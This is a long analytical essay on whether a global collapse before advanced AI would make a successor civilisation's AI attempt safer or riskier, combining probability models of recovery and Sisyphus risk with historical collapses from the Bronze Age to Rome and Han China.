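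Nuclear weapons are also nearly useless in peacetime, whereas companies can sell AI to anyone. A war could have sped up AI research much more in 2013, when Tomasik wrote his essay, than it could now, because companies already compete fiercely to build AI in peacetime. A war that cut off their supply of chips might well slow them down. It could still make AI more dangerous, though, because a government that felt threatened might drop its safety rules even if it didn't spend more on AI.

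It is also unclear whether Tomasik is describing p1 or p2. A disaster that speeds up AI without ending industrial society leaves no successor, so it raises p1 but not p2. This is still a reason to doubt that a catastrophe would delay AI.

Tomasik's argument has to be different for a true successor. He thinks military rivalry might be what brings industry back, in which case the successor would reach advanced AI as a set of armed rivals. That would be dangerous, but the present civilisation developed in much the same way, since its great powers industrialised while fighting each other and were still building up nuclear arsenals when AI research began. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to think p2 would be substantial, but it gives little reason to think p2 would be higher than p1 unless the collapse left the survivors more hostile than people are today. Tomasik expects that it would, because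 he thinks conflicts breed lasting animosity. It is much less certain that the hatred would last through the centuries it takes to rebuild.

### Which civilisations collapse

A participant in the discussion of MacAskill's Sisyphus risk suggested another reason to expect a worse successor. Under a world government, states could not go to war with each other, and one authority could restrict dangerous technologies everywhere. A world with many independent powers has more governments that could start a global war, but it may also be freer. If so, catastrophes will tend to strike more liberal worlds, and the civilisations that replace them will tend to be less liberal.

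Suppose that out of 1,000 possible worlds, 500 are liberal and decentralised and the other 500 each have a single illiberal government. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the liberal worlds collapse before anyone builds advanced AI, but only 5 per cent of the illiberal ones do. Then 100 liberal worlds and 25 illiberal ones collapse, so 80 per cent of the collapsed worlds were liberal. If they all recover and each successor has an even chance of being liberal, regardless of what preceded it, only about 62 of the 125 successors will be liberal. Preventing the collapses would therefore have left about 38 more liberal worlds.

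The participant pointed out that this doesn't depend on today's world being surprisingly liberal, and thought it might even be the main effect of preventing catastrophes before advanced AI. MacAskill makes the same point about catastrophes after advanced AI. He reasons that a world that suffers such a catastrophe is more likely to have been liberal than authoritarian, and so was probably better than average.

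The argument is clever, but it is less useful to people who can already see which type of world they live in. Somebody who knows they are in one of the 500 liberal worlds only needs to compare it with what would probably replace it, and regression to the mean suggests that the replacement would be less liberal. This objection applies less to MacAskill's version, which concerns a world some time after advanced AI, because nobody knows yet whether a single power will run that world.

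Centralised worlds also aren't obviously safer. The law professor Lerner argues that nation-states respond best to existential threats because they have clearer lines of political accountability than global bodies do. If that is true, a world government might suffer more catastrophes than the selection argument assumes. Another participant in the discussion of MacAskill's idea suggested that rulers treat their people better when they fear foreign enemies, so a world government might exploit its people more and face more unrest. Lerner does support the argument's claim that decentralised worlds are worth preserving, since he thinks a global sovereign would be more likely than separate states to threaten humanity's future.

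A decentralised world can also be illiberal. Europe in 1914 had several independent great powers, including the autocratic Russian Empire. If heavily armed autocracies are the most likely to destroy each other, then the worlds that collapse will often be bad ones, and a new civilisation would be an improvement.

The same reasoning can even favour the successor on the odds of an AI catastrophe. A civilisation that destroys itself in a nuclear war has managed one dangerous technology badly, and would quite possibly have managed AI badly too. In OscarD's scenario, two countries go to war because they are racing to build AI. Without the war they would still have been racing, with a high p1, and a successor drawn at random could easily have a lower one. The selection argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a successor's values might be worse than to the claim that its AI would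 be more dangerous. Neither version applies to a collapse caused by a supervolcano, because the chance of an eruption doesn't depend on how a civilisation is governed.

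## The case that the odds stay about the same, and a calculation of what would change them

Optimists and pessimists about a successor agree that a different civilisation would get a different result with AI. Some people think instead that a successor would have about the same odds as people today, because it would face the same problem under the same pressures. Others think the odds might well change, but that nobody can say in which direction. This is roughly OscarD's view, and MacAskill's is close to it. Although MacAskill suspects that p2 is higher than p1, he wrote in the comments under his essay that he was "genuinely unsure" whether catastrophes short of extinction raise or lower the chance of an existential one later.

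### The same technical problem

Alignment would be as hard in 2300 as it is now, but the successor might not be at a technical disadvantage, even if every paper on alignment were lost. A participant in the discussion of MacAskill's essay pointed out that many of today's alignment techniques, such as training a system by rewarding good behaviour, are closely related to the techniques that make AI capable in the first place. A civilisation that had worked out how to build advanced AI would probably have discovered them in the process. Nobody knows whether these techniques will work on superintelligence. If they don't, the successor would quite possibly have the same inadequate techniques that we do.

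A more careful civilisation could do better on the same problem, but the problem's difficulty limits how much better. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 40 per cent chance that alignment is so easy that any civilisation would manage it, a 40 per cent chance that it is so hard that every civilisation would fail, and a 20 per cent chance that the outcome depends on how careful people are. Then the most careful civilisation still fails 40 per cent of the time, and the most reckless one fails 60 per cent of the time. In this example, differences in wisdom, trauma and democracy can change the chance of failure by at most 20 percentage points.

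### Competition and the freedom to be careful

A civilisation may not be free to choose how careful it is. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Jared Diamond called this the worst mistake humanity ever made, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he admits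 that no early farmers left written accounts saying they would rather not have farmed, but he finds the explanation plausible enough to take the worry seriously.

He describes three conditions that could let people choose. A world government could ban practices that pay off in competition but that nobody wants. Separate states could coordinate well enough to restrain each other. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are missing, then

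P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. For example, if each of the three terms is 80 per cent, the bound is about 51 per cent. To bring the bound below 5 per cent with three equal terms, each has to be below about 37 per cent. Setting them that low takes a lot of confidence about how states will behave in the far future.

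The bound sets aside worlds where humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI seizes power first, so it isn't an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. But the same pressures affect whether anyone can risk building AI slowly. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain how two rational states can fail to reach a bargain that would suit them both. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory in that proportion and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might then grow stronger still and demand the rest. A treaty to slow down AI has a similar weakness, because whichever country came out of the pause ahead could break it.

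Assadi doesn't discuss collapse, but his argument is easy to extend to it. If OscarD's laboratory of 2300 has a rival one year behind it, its staff will have to decide whether to let the rival win, however thoughtful they are. Competition would push societies with wiser institutions and societies with harsher values towards the same behaviour, so the benefits of the first and the extra damage from the second would both be smaller than the optimists and pessimists expect.

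How far it would push them is less clear. Assadi himself notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer and the restrictions probably slowed their growth. He also describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of fishing licences, drew lots for places to fish, moved along one place each day and policed the system themselves. A few dozen boats are easier to watch than the world's computers, but the example shows that rivals don't always need a government to enforce limits on them.

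A collapse could also change which of the three conditions hold. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar jump could take a country from 15 per cent to about 95 per cent and let it conquer everyone else. Recovery might be even more uneven than that. If one region rebuilt industry a century before the others, it would have no rivals to race and could take its time developing AI. It could also become a global tyranny, which Assadi warns might be much more stable than any so far.

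Other changes seem less promising. Isolation might protect some survivors of a collapse, as it protected the way of life of remote islanders such as the Andamanese, whom farmers had no ships to reach. That protection would end once somebody rebuilt ocean-going ships, long before anybody rebuilt a chip plant. Assadi also thinks that fast technological change has weakened competitive selection in recent centuries, because each new level of technology arrived before any set of institutions had time to win out at the previous one. If survivors spent 300 years at the level of steam and sail, selection would have that time, and the states that eventually reached AI might be the ones that had been best at winning wars with steam-age weapons.

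So competition is a good reason to expect similar odds only if you think the rebuilt world would be about as divided as this one.

### Being unsure which way

Being unsure whether the odds would rise or fall is different from thinking they would stay the same, but the two often give the same result in a calculation. Suppose p1 is 50 per cent, and p2 is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent. The average of p2 is also 50 per cent, and only the average affects the overall chance of disaster.

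This no longer holds when p1 is close to zero or 100 per cent. If p1 is 5 per cent, the successor can be at most 5 percentage points safer but up to 95 points more dangerous. Someone who knew nothing about the successor and spread their guesses for p2 evenly between zero and 100 per cent would get an average of 50 per cent. They should therefore expect the successor to do worse than the present civilisation if they think p1 is close to zero, and better if they think it is close to 100 per cent. This is close to MacAskill's regression to the mean, but it doesn't require knowing the average of histories that never happened.

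But hardly anyone is that ignorant. The successor would be working on the same technical problem, so anyone with a view on how hard alignment is should move their estimate of p2 towards their estimate of p1.

### The break-even condition

This section calculates how much better a successor would have to be before a collapse lowered the overall risk. The formulas follow by arithmetic from the definitions of p1, p2 and x, and don't come from MacAskill or any of the other writers.

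After a collapse, the total risk, from non-recovery or an AI catastrophe, is

x + (1 − x)p2.

Without the collapse the risk is p1. The collapse lowers it only if x + (1 − x)p2 < p1, which rearranges to

p2 < (p1 − x)/(1 − x).

Suppose x, the chance of never recovering, is 5 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because whether industry could be rebuilt is a separate question. If p1 is 10 per cent, p2 must be below 5.3 per cent for the collapse to improve the odds, so the successor has to be nearly twice as safe. The threshold for p2 rises to 47.4 per cent if p1 is 50 per cent, and to 89.5 per cent if p1 is 90 per cent. If p1 is 5 per cent or less, no successor is safe enough, because the chance of never recovering is at least as large as the danger that the collapse would avoid.

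The required improvement, p1 minus the threshold, is x(1 − p1)/(1 − x). It shrinks as p1 rises because a failed recovery eliminates only the chance that things would have gone well without a collapse, and that loss is small for someone who puts the chance at one in ten.

If the odds stay exactly the same, so that p2 equals p1, the total risk after a collapse is p1 + x(1 − p1). This is higher than p1 whenever x is above zero and p1 is below 100 per cent. For example, if p1 is 50 per cent and x is 5 per cent, the total risk is 52.5 per cent. So people who expect a successor to handle AI equally well should still think that a collapse harms humanity's long-run prospects, if only slightly.

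The thresholds for pessimists can be harder to meet than they look. In the earlier invented case, there is a 40 per cent probability that alignment is too hard for anyone and a 20 per cent probability that it depends on care. If the present civilisation would fail in half of the cases that depend on care, p1 is 50 per cent. To get p2 below 47.4 per cent, the successor would have to fail in fewer than 37 per cent of those cases. Lowering the total by less than 3 percentage points therefore requires cutting the preventable failures by about a quarter.

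At a p1 of 90 per cent, p1 and the threshold differ by about half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate the risk from a society that doesn't exist yet to within half a point, or even to within 20 points. So for an extreme pessimist about the present, the condition is little more than a test of whether they think the successor would be better at all.

### If the successor's future is worth less, or more

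So far the calculation treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes a version of this assumption. It criticises *Maxipok*, a principle suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that makes reducing existential risk the sole priority for anyone who gives all times equal weight. The paper argues that this exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, with little in between. Futures might divide this way if any society that survives eventually converges on something close to the best form, in which case it hardly matters who survives. Without that convergence, a successor might avoid catastrophe and still lose most of the value its future could have had.

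To include this, let v be the value of the successor's future, if it avoids catastrophe, as a share of the value of the present civilisation's future if *it* avoids catastrophe. Count an AI catastrophe and a failed recovery as worth nothing. The collapse then improves the expected value of the future only if (1 − x)(1 − p2)v is greater than 1 − p1, which means

p2 < 1 − (1 − p1)/[(1 − x)v].

With x still at 5 per cent, the highest break-even values of p2 are as follows.

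| First-attempt risk (p1) | Future worth 80% as much | Equally good future | Future worth 120% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none low enough | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 91.2% |

A modest loss of value in the successor's future makes a large difference when p1 is in the middle of the range. Somebody who puts p1 at 50 per cent and thinks the successor's future would be 80 per cent as good needs a p2 below 34.2 per cent instead of 47.4. On the same assumption about value, if p1 is below 24 per cent, even a successor certain to avoid catastrophe wouldn't make up for the loss. Conversely, if the successor's future would be a fifth better, a person with a p1 of 10 per cent could accept a successor twice as dangerous as the present civilisation.

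MacAskill can't tell whether a collapse would raise or lower the quality of the future, so he can't say whether v is above or below one. People also set v by their own values, so the theocrat and the liberal of the last section would choose different numbers for the same successor. Counting every catastrophe as zero also overvalues some of them. An entrenched tyranny that tortured its subjects forever would be worth less than nothing, and anyone who expects such outcomes has to give them negative values.

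### The deaths that the calculation leaves out

None of these formulas includes the deaths caused by the collapse. A collapse that killed seven billion people would get the same score as one that killed nobody if x, p2 and v were the same. So "the collapse lowers the risk" means only that it lowers the chance of permanently losing the future, and the collapse could still be bad on balance.

The calculation can include the deaths through a term d, which is the badness of the deaths and the suffering around them as a share of the value of a successful future. The condition becomes (1 − x)(1 − p2)v − d > 1 − p1. With p1 at 50 per cent, x at 5 per cent and v at one, a d of one tenth lowers the threshold for p2 from 47.4 to 36.8 per cent. Someone who accepts the estimate Rendall cites, that extinction is about a million times worse than a war that leaves one per cent of people alive, would set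 d at about one millionth, which would hardly change the threshold. Setting d that low is an ethical judgement, and anyone who leaves d out makes the same judgement without defending it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks instead what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His paper is about when to build AI, not about collapse, but if only existing people count, p2 doesn't matter, because nobody alive today will be around in 2300 to benefit from a careful successor. A collapse that killed seven billion of the world's eight billion people would kill 87.5 per cent of them. Even if every AI catastrophe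 killed everyone, p1 would have to be above 87.5 per cent for the collapse to kill fewer existing people on average. This calculation ignores the hunger of the survivors and whatever good AI might have done them.

### When collapse can happen more than once

A successor could also collapse before building advanced AI, and so could the civilisation after it. Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, separates the present "time of perils" from all later ones because civilisation can never return to the present one. This is the same distinction as between p1 and p2. But the effect of repetition alone is easier to see if every civilisation has the same AI risk, p.

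Let c be the chance that a civilisation collapses before it builds advanced AI, and let F be the chance that things eventually end in failure, through either non-recovery or an AI catastrophe. With probability 1 − c the civilisation reaches AI and fails with probability p. With probability c it collapses, after which it either never recovers or starts again with the same F as before:

F = (1 − c)p + c[x + (1 − x)F].

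Solving for F gives

F = [cx + (1 − c)p]/[1 − c(1 − x)].

Like the break-even condition, this calculation does not come from any of the sources. With p at 10 per cent, x at 5 per cent and c, the chance of collapse each time, at 50 per cent, F is 14.3 per cent. If c is 90 per cent, F is 37.9 per cent, and most of that comes from the greater chance that a recovery fails when there are many of them.

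When x is zero, F equals p for any c below one. However many times civilisation collapses and recovers before AI, only one civilisation attempts to build it, and that attempt carries the usual risk, p.

Bostrom's earlier paper *The Future of Humanity* calls a cycle that goes on forever *recurrent collapse* and argues that it would be hard to sustain. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including any that saw it coming, yet never strong enough to kill everyone. If the cause depended on local accidents, or if a competent civilisation could counteract it, some civilisation would eventually escape. Bostrom therefore expects the cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable civilisation or some transformed, "posthuman" condition. The cycle also ends under the formula, but the formula unrealistically keeps c and x fixed in every round. Each civilisation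 might learn from the last, and each might also find less coal and ore within easy reach.

### When the collapse comes after AI

MacAskill's Sisyphus risk looks similar and works quite differently. In his model, p is the chance of an existential catastrophe on each run through the dangerous period, and q is the chance that a civilisation which gets through safely then suffers a setback and has to start again. He writes the eventual risk as E = p + (1 − p)qE, so that

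E = p/[1 − (1 − p)q].

With p and q both at 10 per cent, E is about 11 per cent, so repetition now raises the risk even though MacAskill assumes that civilisation always recovers. With p at 10 per cent and q at 50 per cent, E is 18.2 per cent, whereas an even chance of collapse *before* AI, with certain recovery, would leave the risk at 10 per cent. As q approaches one, so does E. A collapse after AI adds risk because civilisation has to repeat the transition, like a traveller who is sent back after crossing a rotten bridge and has to cross it again. If she were turned back before reaching the bridge, she would still have only one crossing to make.

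The timing matters because a collapse before AI replaces the present civilisation's attempt at developing it with a successor's, which can lower the risk if the successor is good enough. Once an attempt has succeeded, a collapse can only raise the risk, because the successor would have to succeed again.

A participant in the discussion of MacAskill's essay argued that if the transition to superintelligence carries a 10 per cent existential risk, the world before it is worth only 90 per cent of the world after it. Suppose x is 5 per cent and a collapse sends humanity back to face the same 10 per cent risk. The future is then worth 95 per cent of 90 per cent, or 85.5 per cent, of its value once the transition is safely over. A collapse before AI lowers that value from 90 to 85.5 per cent, while a collapse just after the transition lowers it from 100 to 85.5 per cent, more than three times the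 loss.

The boundary isn't sharp. MacAskill conceded that a disaster striking when the alignment problem was half solved would matter for similar reasons. Two participants argued that losing ten years of progress, rather than a century, could make people repeat much of the dangerous period. One objection to worrying about q at all is that an aligned superintelligence would prevent pandemics and wars. MacAskill thinks this is too optimistic about the first few decades, when several rival powers might control such systems and trust each other no more than they do now.

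### Chance and ignorance

The best objection to Sisyphus risk came from a reader who distinguished two reasons for giving something a probability of 50 per cent. The outcome may be random, like the toss of a fair coin, or it may be fixed but unknown, like the toss of a coin that has either two heads or two tails. If alignment is like the second coin, the descendants of a civilisation that solved it once would solve it again. MacAskill agreed that this was a great point. Another participant added that most real risks fall somewhere between the two.

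A worked example (with invented numbers again) shows how much this matters. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, or hard, in which case each attempt has a 90 per cent chance. Before anyone has tried, the risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%.

Now suppose the attempt succeeds. Success happens 90 per cent of the time if alignment is easy and only 10 per cent of the time if it is hard, so the chance that it is easy rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If a later disaster forces humanity to try again, the risk is

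0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

With a 10 per cent chance of one such disaster, Sisyphus risk adds 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.18, or 0.9 percentage points, to the original 50. If the 50 per cent were pure chance, like the fair coin, it would add 2.5 percentage points. The lower figure holds even if the survivors don't remember how their ancestors succeeded, because the 10 and 90 per cent chances already apply to people starting from scratch. The earlier success matters only as evidence that the problem is easy in their world.

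A collapse before AI provides no such evidence, so the successor's risk is still 50 per cent, even after five collapses. The risk would be lower only if the successor failed less often than the present civilisation in the easy world, the hard world or both.

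## What past collapses show about recovery

The break-even calculation used an illustrative figure of 5 per cent for x, the chance of never recovering. We can't get the real figure from history, because no collapse so far has covered the whole world. But people have rebuilt after losing their states, their cities and even their writing, which gives some idea of how long recovery takes and what people learn from it.

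### What counts as a collapse

Many archaeologists start from Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse. *Theories and Models* (Sabin Roman, 2023) summarises it as a society's quick loss of a large part of its established social and political complexity. A complex society has specialised occupations, a governing elite, laws, monuments and organised trade, and it holds a large territory together as one political unit. It has collapsed when most of these shrink or disappear.

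Tainter's definition doesn't require anyone to die. A kingdom that broke up into villages could count as a collapse even if its people ate as well as before. The collapse in OscarD's scenario, which ends industry everywhere and kills billions, is far more severe than the definition requires.

The number of states that have ended is a poor guide to how many societies have had to recover. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, lists start and end dates for more than 440 states over about 5,000 years in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). He warns that an end date may mark a complete breakdown, a new form of government or just a new ruling family. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an ending, although Rome was then close to the height of its power.

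### Five cases

Around 1200 BC, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey broke up, and attackers destroyed Ugarit, a trading city on the Syrian coast. Historians often date this collapse to 1177 BC, though it took decades. The region's states relied on each other for food and for the tin they needed to make bronze, so trouble in one spread to the rest. Kemp discusses the collapse in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), and Florian Jehn, who reviews research on collapse, summarises the book in *The people's history of collapse* (2025).

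Greek palace clerks kept accounts in a script called Linear B, which disappeared along with the palaces. Greeks did not write again for about 400 years, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Their towns began to grow again at about the same time. Throughout those centuries Greeks continued to farm and speak Greek, and scribes in Egypt and the Phoenician ports continued to write.

The western Roman Empire lost its last emperor in 476. In ACOUP's essay series *Rome* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux finds few signs of a sharp break in language, literature or religion, and describes the new kingdoms of the west as successors of the empire. But population fell sharply. Devereaux rejects the old explanation that the barbarians killed everyone, since fairly few of them crossed the frontier and the people of the provinces mostly kept their language and religion.

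The economy fared much worse than the culture. According to a University of Waterloo account of the empire's resources, the western government lost the taxes of its richest remaining province and the grain that fed Rome when the Vandals captured Roman Africa in 439. Large workshops that made tableware, weapons and clothing shut down, and by some measures the decline lasted a thousand years. The account cites the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins, who argues that ordinary people would have experienced a radical fall in their standard of living.

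Estimates of how long the population took to recover are rough. David Friedman, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Dark Ages* (2017), took his from a graph in an old historical atlas. It shows 36 million people in AD 200 and about 30 million by 450, followed by another 150 years of decline. The population passed its Roman peak in about 1000, some five and a half centuries after the western empire fell. The city of Rome may have had a million inhabitants at its height, and did not reach that number again until the 1930s.

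Whether the Maya recovered from collapse depends on whether the question is about the people or their southern cities. The cities of the southern lowlands, in what is now Guatemala and its neighbours, declined between about 800 and 900 AD. Their kings stopped putting up dated monuments, and most people eventually left. Cities further north, such as Chichén Itzá, did well for some time afterwards. Maya scribes were still writing books when the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. But nobody rebuilt the southern cities, and forest covered many of them.

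In China, the Han dynasty ended in 220. Apart from a few decades under the Jin dynasty, the country stayed divided until the Sui reunified it in 589. Officials counted nearly 58 million people in AD 2 but only about 16 million in 280. Wars and epidemics killed many people, but much of the drop came from the state losing track of its subjects, many of whom had moved away or taken shelter with landowners who didn't report them. By 609, the count was back up to about 46 million. Chinese writing, the Confucian classics and the belief that China ought to be one empire all survived the centuries of division.

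The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's people, but Europe kept its states and trade, and Europeans were printing books about a century later. But England probably did not regain its 1340s population until the seventeenth century, partly because the plague kept coming back.

Jongman (2007), a historian of the Roman economy, calls the plague a blessing in disguise for those who survived it. But he would not call their higher incomes economic growth, which he defines as a long period in which population and income per head rise together. Population fell in both European disasters, but people had more each after the plague and, in Ward-Perkins's view, less each after the fall of Rome.

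Even the society that kept its government and books took centuries to regain its former population. A recovery that led to OscarD's laboratory in 2300 would therefore be fairly quick, although a successor might not need today's population to build advanced AI.

The cases also suggest that knowledge is more likely to last when more than one group uses it. Linear B died out, and few people besides a small group of palace clerks had any use for it. Latin survived because the Church needed it as much as the emperors had, and the Confucian classics had readers under every dynasty. Knowledge of how to make advanced chips looks more like Linear B, because a few companies hold it and nobody else can use it.

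### Studies of many collapses at once

Five famous cases are a small and biased sample, so some researchers have tried to compare many more. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of population, assuming that more people leave more behind. Their data covered 16 regions and 30,000 years. They fitted a growth curve to each region's data and counted a downturn wherever the index fell clearly below the curve, finding 154 in total.

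The median length of the 154 downturns was 98 years. About 30 per cent ended within 50 years, 31 per cent lasted between 100 and 500 years, and 19 per cent lasted longer than 500. Only about a third involved a drop of more than half.

These figures are not quite recovery times, because a downturn ends when the index gets back into the range that the growth curve allows for, which may still be below where it started. In 86 per cent of cases it was. To measure how much each population had regained, Riris and colleagues took the index at the start of the downturn (b), at its lowest point (x, which here has nothing to do with the non-recovery risk) and at its end (e), and calculated

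resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1.

A score of one means the population had fully recovered, and zero means it had regained nothing. The median score was 0.64, equivalent to regaining about 78 per cent of the loss. A typical prehistoric population therefore regained most of its losses within about a century, but another downturn often struck before it had fully recovered.

Their main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better. They speculate that survivors learned more about their land and passed on what worked. Jehn took this as a warning that modern civilisation might be slow to recover from a collapse because it has had little practice.

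However, Riris and colleagues calculate the frequency of each downturn by dividing its place in the region's sequence (first, second, third and so on) by the downturn's length, so a short downturn gets a high frequency almost by definition. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, which seems likely, some of the link between frequency and resilience comes from this definition.

At least one well-studied society, the Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States, shows the opposite pattern. They went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). That article describes *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which treats slow recovery as a symptom of ageing. Practice at surviving disasters may help a society up to a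 point, but repeated disasters can also weaken it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger after a worldwide collapse.

Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues analysed states with a method that medical researchers use to study the risk of death at different ages. The study covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then stayed about level.

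An earlier study of 42 empires, which Kemp mentions, found instead that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The new result also depends on what counts as an ending, since Kemp's original list included both coups and catastrophes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp has worked, says that he and his collaborators have since recoded the data using a stricter definition based on the loss of sovereignty.

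If the result is even roughly right, any rules for AI that survivors agreed on long before anyone could build it might not last until they were needed. Suppose the new states of 2100 sign a treaty against racing to build AI, and the treaty first matters two hundred years later. By then, many of the governments that signed it will have fallen, and their replacements may not feel bound by it. A treaty could outlast its signatories, as the Church outlasted the empire, but only if people continued to have a reason to maintain it. According to University of Exeter coverage of the study, some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, though they had to reinvent themselves to do it.

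### How long from the very beginning

Jehn (2024) estimated that recovery would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, if survivors had to start again as hunter-gatherers. He allowed about 2,000 years to establish farming, about 2,500 to get from early farming to a complex society without industry, and 500 to reach the level of today's richest countries. He based the second figure on a study by Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer, who found a typical growth period of about 2,500 years in the histories of 23 regions.

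Jehn presents these figures as very rough. He writes that most of the population declines in the radiocarbon study took between 100 and 500 years to recover from, but only 31 per cent did, so he makes early recoveries sound more uniform than they were. He also assumes good conditions at every stage, including a climate as stable as that of the last 10,000 years. Modern humans had existed for most of 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so 2,000 years is how long the step to farming takes once it starts, and it might not start for a very long time.

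Most collapses that people worry about would not send everyone back that far. Survivors who still had seeds, ploughs and books would face mainly the last step, which takes about 500 years on Jehn's figures. That would put OscarD's laboratory closer to 2550 than to 2300. He points out that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could copy countries that had already industrialised, while survivors would have only whatever records were left.

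### Why complex societies fall

The causes of past collapses matter because a successor might run into them again. Sabin Roman reviews the usual explanations, including exhausted soil, drought, invasion, epidemics and class conflict, and objects to nearly all of them on similar grounds. The society had usually survived the same trouble before. The Minoans of Crete had already survived earthquakes, and the Romans had fought off raiders on their frontiers for centuries. Shortages are an especially weak explanation, because rulers often respond to them by expanding their administration to store and share out what there is.

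Some theorists therefore look for something that weakens a society from within until an ordinary shock can bring it down. In 1377 the North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued that a ruling group starts out with strong solidarity and loses it as its leaders become remote from everyone else, until a more united group from the edge of the society takes power. Kemp offers a similar modern theory in *Goliath's Curse*. In Jehn's summary, institutions that extract wealth for a few people increase inequality, which feeds corruption and fights within the elite. These weaken the state until the next drought or war brings it down.

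This explains why a society might survive nine droughts and fall in the tenth. But Sabin Roman's objection applies here too, since nearly every state has had inequality and quarrelling elites. The Resilience article gives an estimate that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. To show that inequality brought the empire down, Kemp would need to compare it with equally unequal empires that survived. Even if he is right about premodern states, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy an equal society as easily as an unequal one.

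### Wiser, or only later

People learn some things from collapse. If Riris and colleagues are right, survivors got better at living with bad years, and their descendants benefited. This lesson is narrow, as Beckstead expected, because it concerns the kind of trouble people had just been through. There is much less evidence that rebuilt societies understood why the earlier ones had failed.

The Tang dynasty seems to have learned more from the recent fall of the Sui than the Sui had learned from nearly four centuries of division. The Sui emperors had scholars who had read the histories. Yet after reunifying China in 589, they worked their subjects ruthlessly on canals and walls and launched several disastrous invasions of Korea. Rebellions had destroyed the dynasty by 618. The Tang, who came next, governed much better and lasted almost 300 years, possibly because they had just watched the Sui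 fail.

Classical Greeks knew the Mycenaeans mainly from epic poems about heroes and had no idea why their palaces had fallen. The stones in the walls of Mycenae looked too big for people to move, so the Greeks told stories in which giants called Cyclopes had built the walls. A successor civilisation with printed books should know more about its predecessor, but the Greek example shows how much knowledge can be lost in a few centuries without writing.

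Medieval Europeans had books about Rome, and these mostly made their rulers want to restore it. In 800, more than three centuries after the last western emperor, the pope crowned Charlemagne emperor in Rome. If researchers in 2300 remember the twenty-first century as a golden age of flight and antibiotics, its collapse may not deter them from trying to match it.

Some rebuilt societies were arguably better governed. The Greek cities that grew up after the palaces fell experimented with citizen assemblies, and Athens became a democracy, though one that kept slaves and excluded women. But that happened about 700 years after the collapse and in only some of the cities, so it's hard to give the collapse much credit. In Kemp's account of early settlements, as Jehn retells it, people threw off their rulers and lived as equals for a time, but hierarchy often returned and the cycle started again.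 A successor that needed 300 or 500 years to reach advanced AI would have plenty of time to lose whatever equality the collapse had brought.

### Collapse as relief

There is an older argument that collapse was good for most of the people who lived through it. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that early states had to force people to live in them, because life there meant disease, poor food and often slavery. If so, the fall of such a state could have let people escape these conditions. Publishers Weekly's short review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* mentions physical evidence of how hard early farming was, including women's knees and toes deformed by hours of grinding grain.

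Kemp extends the argument from early states to empires. According to Jehn's summary, Kemp thinks that most people grew taller and healthier after the Bronze Age collapses, that collapse often wiped out debts, and that founding states was usually bloodier than their collapse. Historians wrote mainly about the losses of the rich, because the rich left the records.

The western Roman Empire is the best-studied test. Koepke and Baten collected data on skeletons from 314 sites across Europe and found that people did not get taller under the empire but did in the fifth and sixth centuries, after it had broken down in the west. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* describes a chart with the same pattern. It calls Devereaux the first ancient historian its author had come across who knew the skeletal evidence but denied that something had gone terribly wrong with people's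 health.

Devereaux doesn't think it's absurd to suggest that collapse brought people relief, but he finds that most of the archaeological evidence contradicts the idea. People may have grown taller after Rome fell, but many other signs of well-being got worse. The Scholar's Stage's *Health Isn’t Wealth, pt. II* likewise treats height as a poor guide to how well off people were, and Rome is its clearest example.

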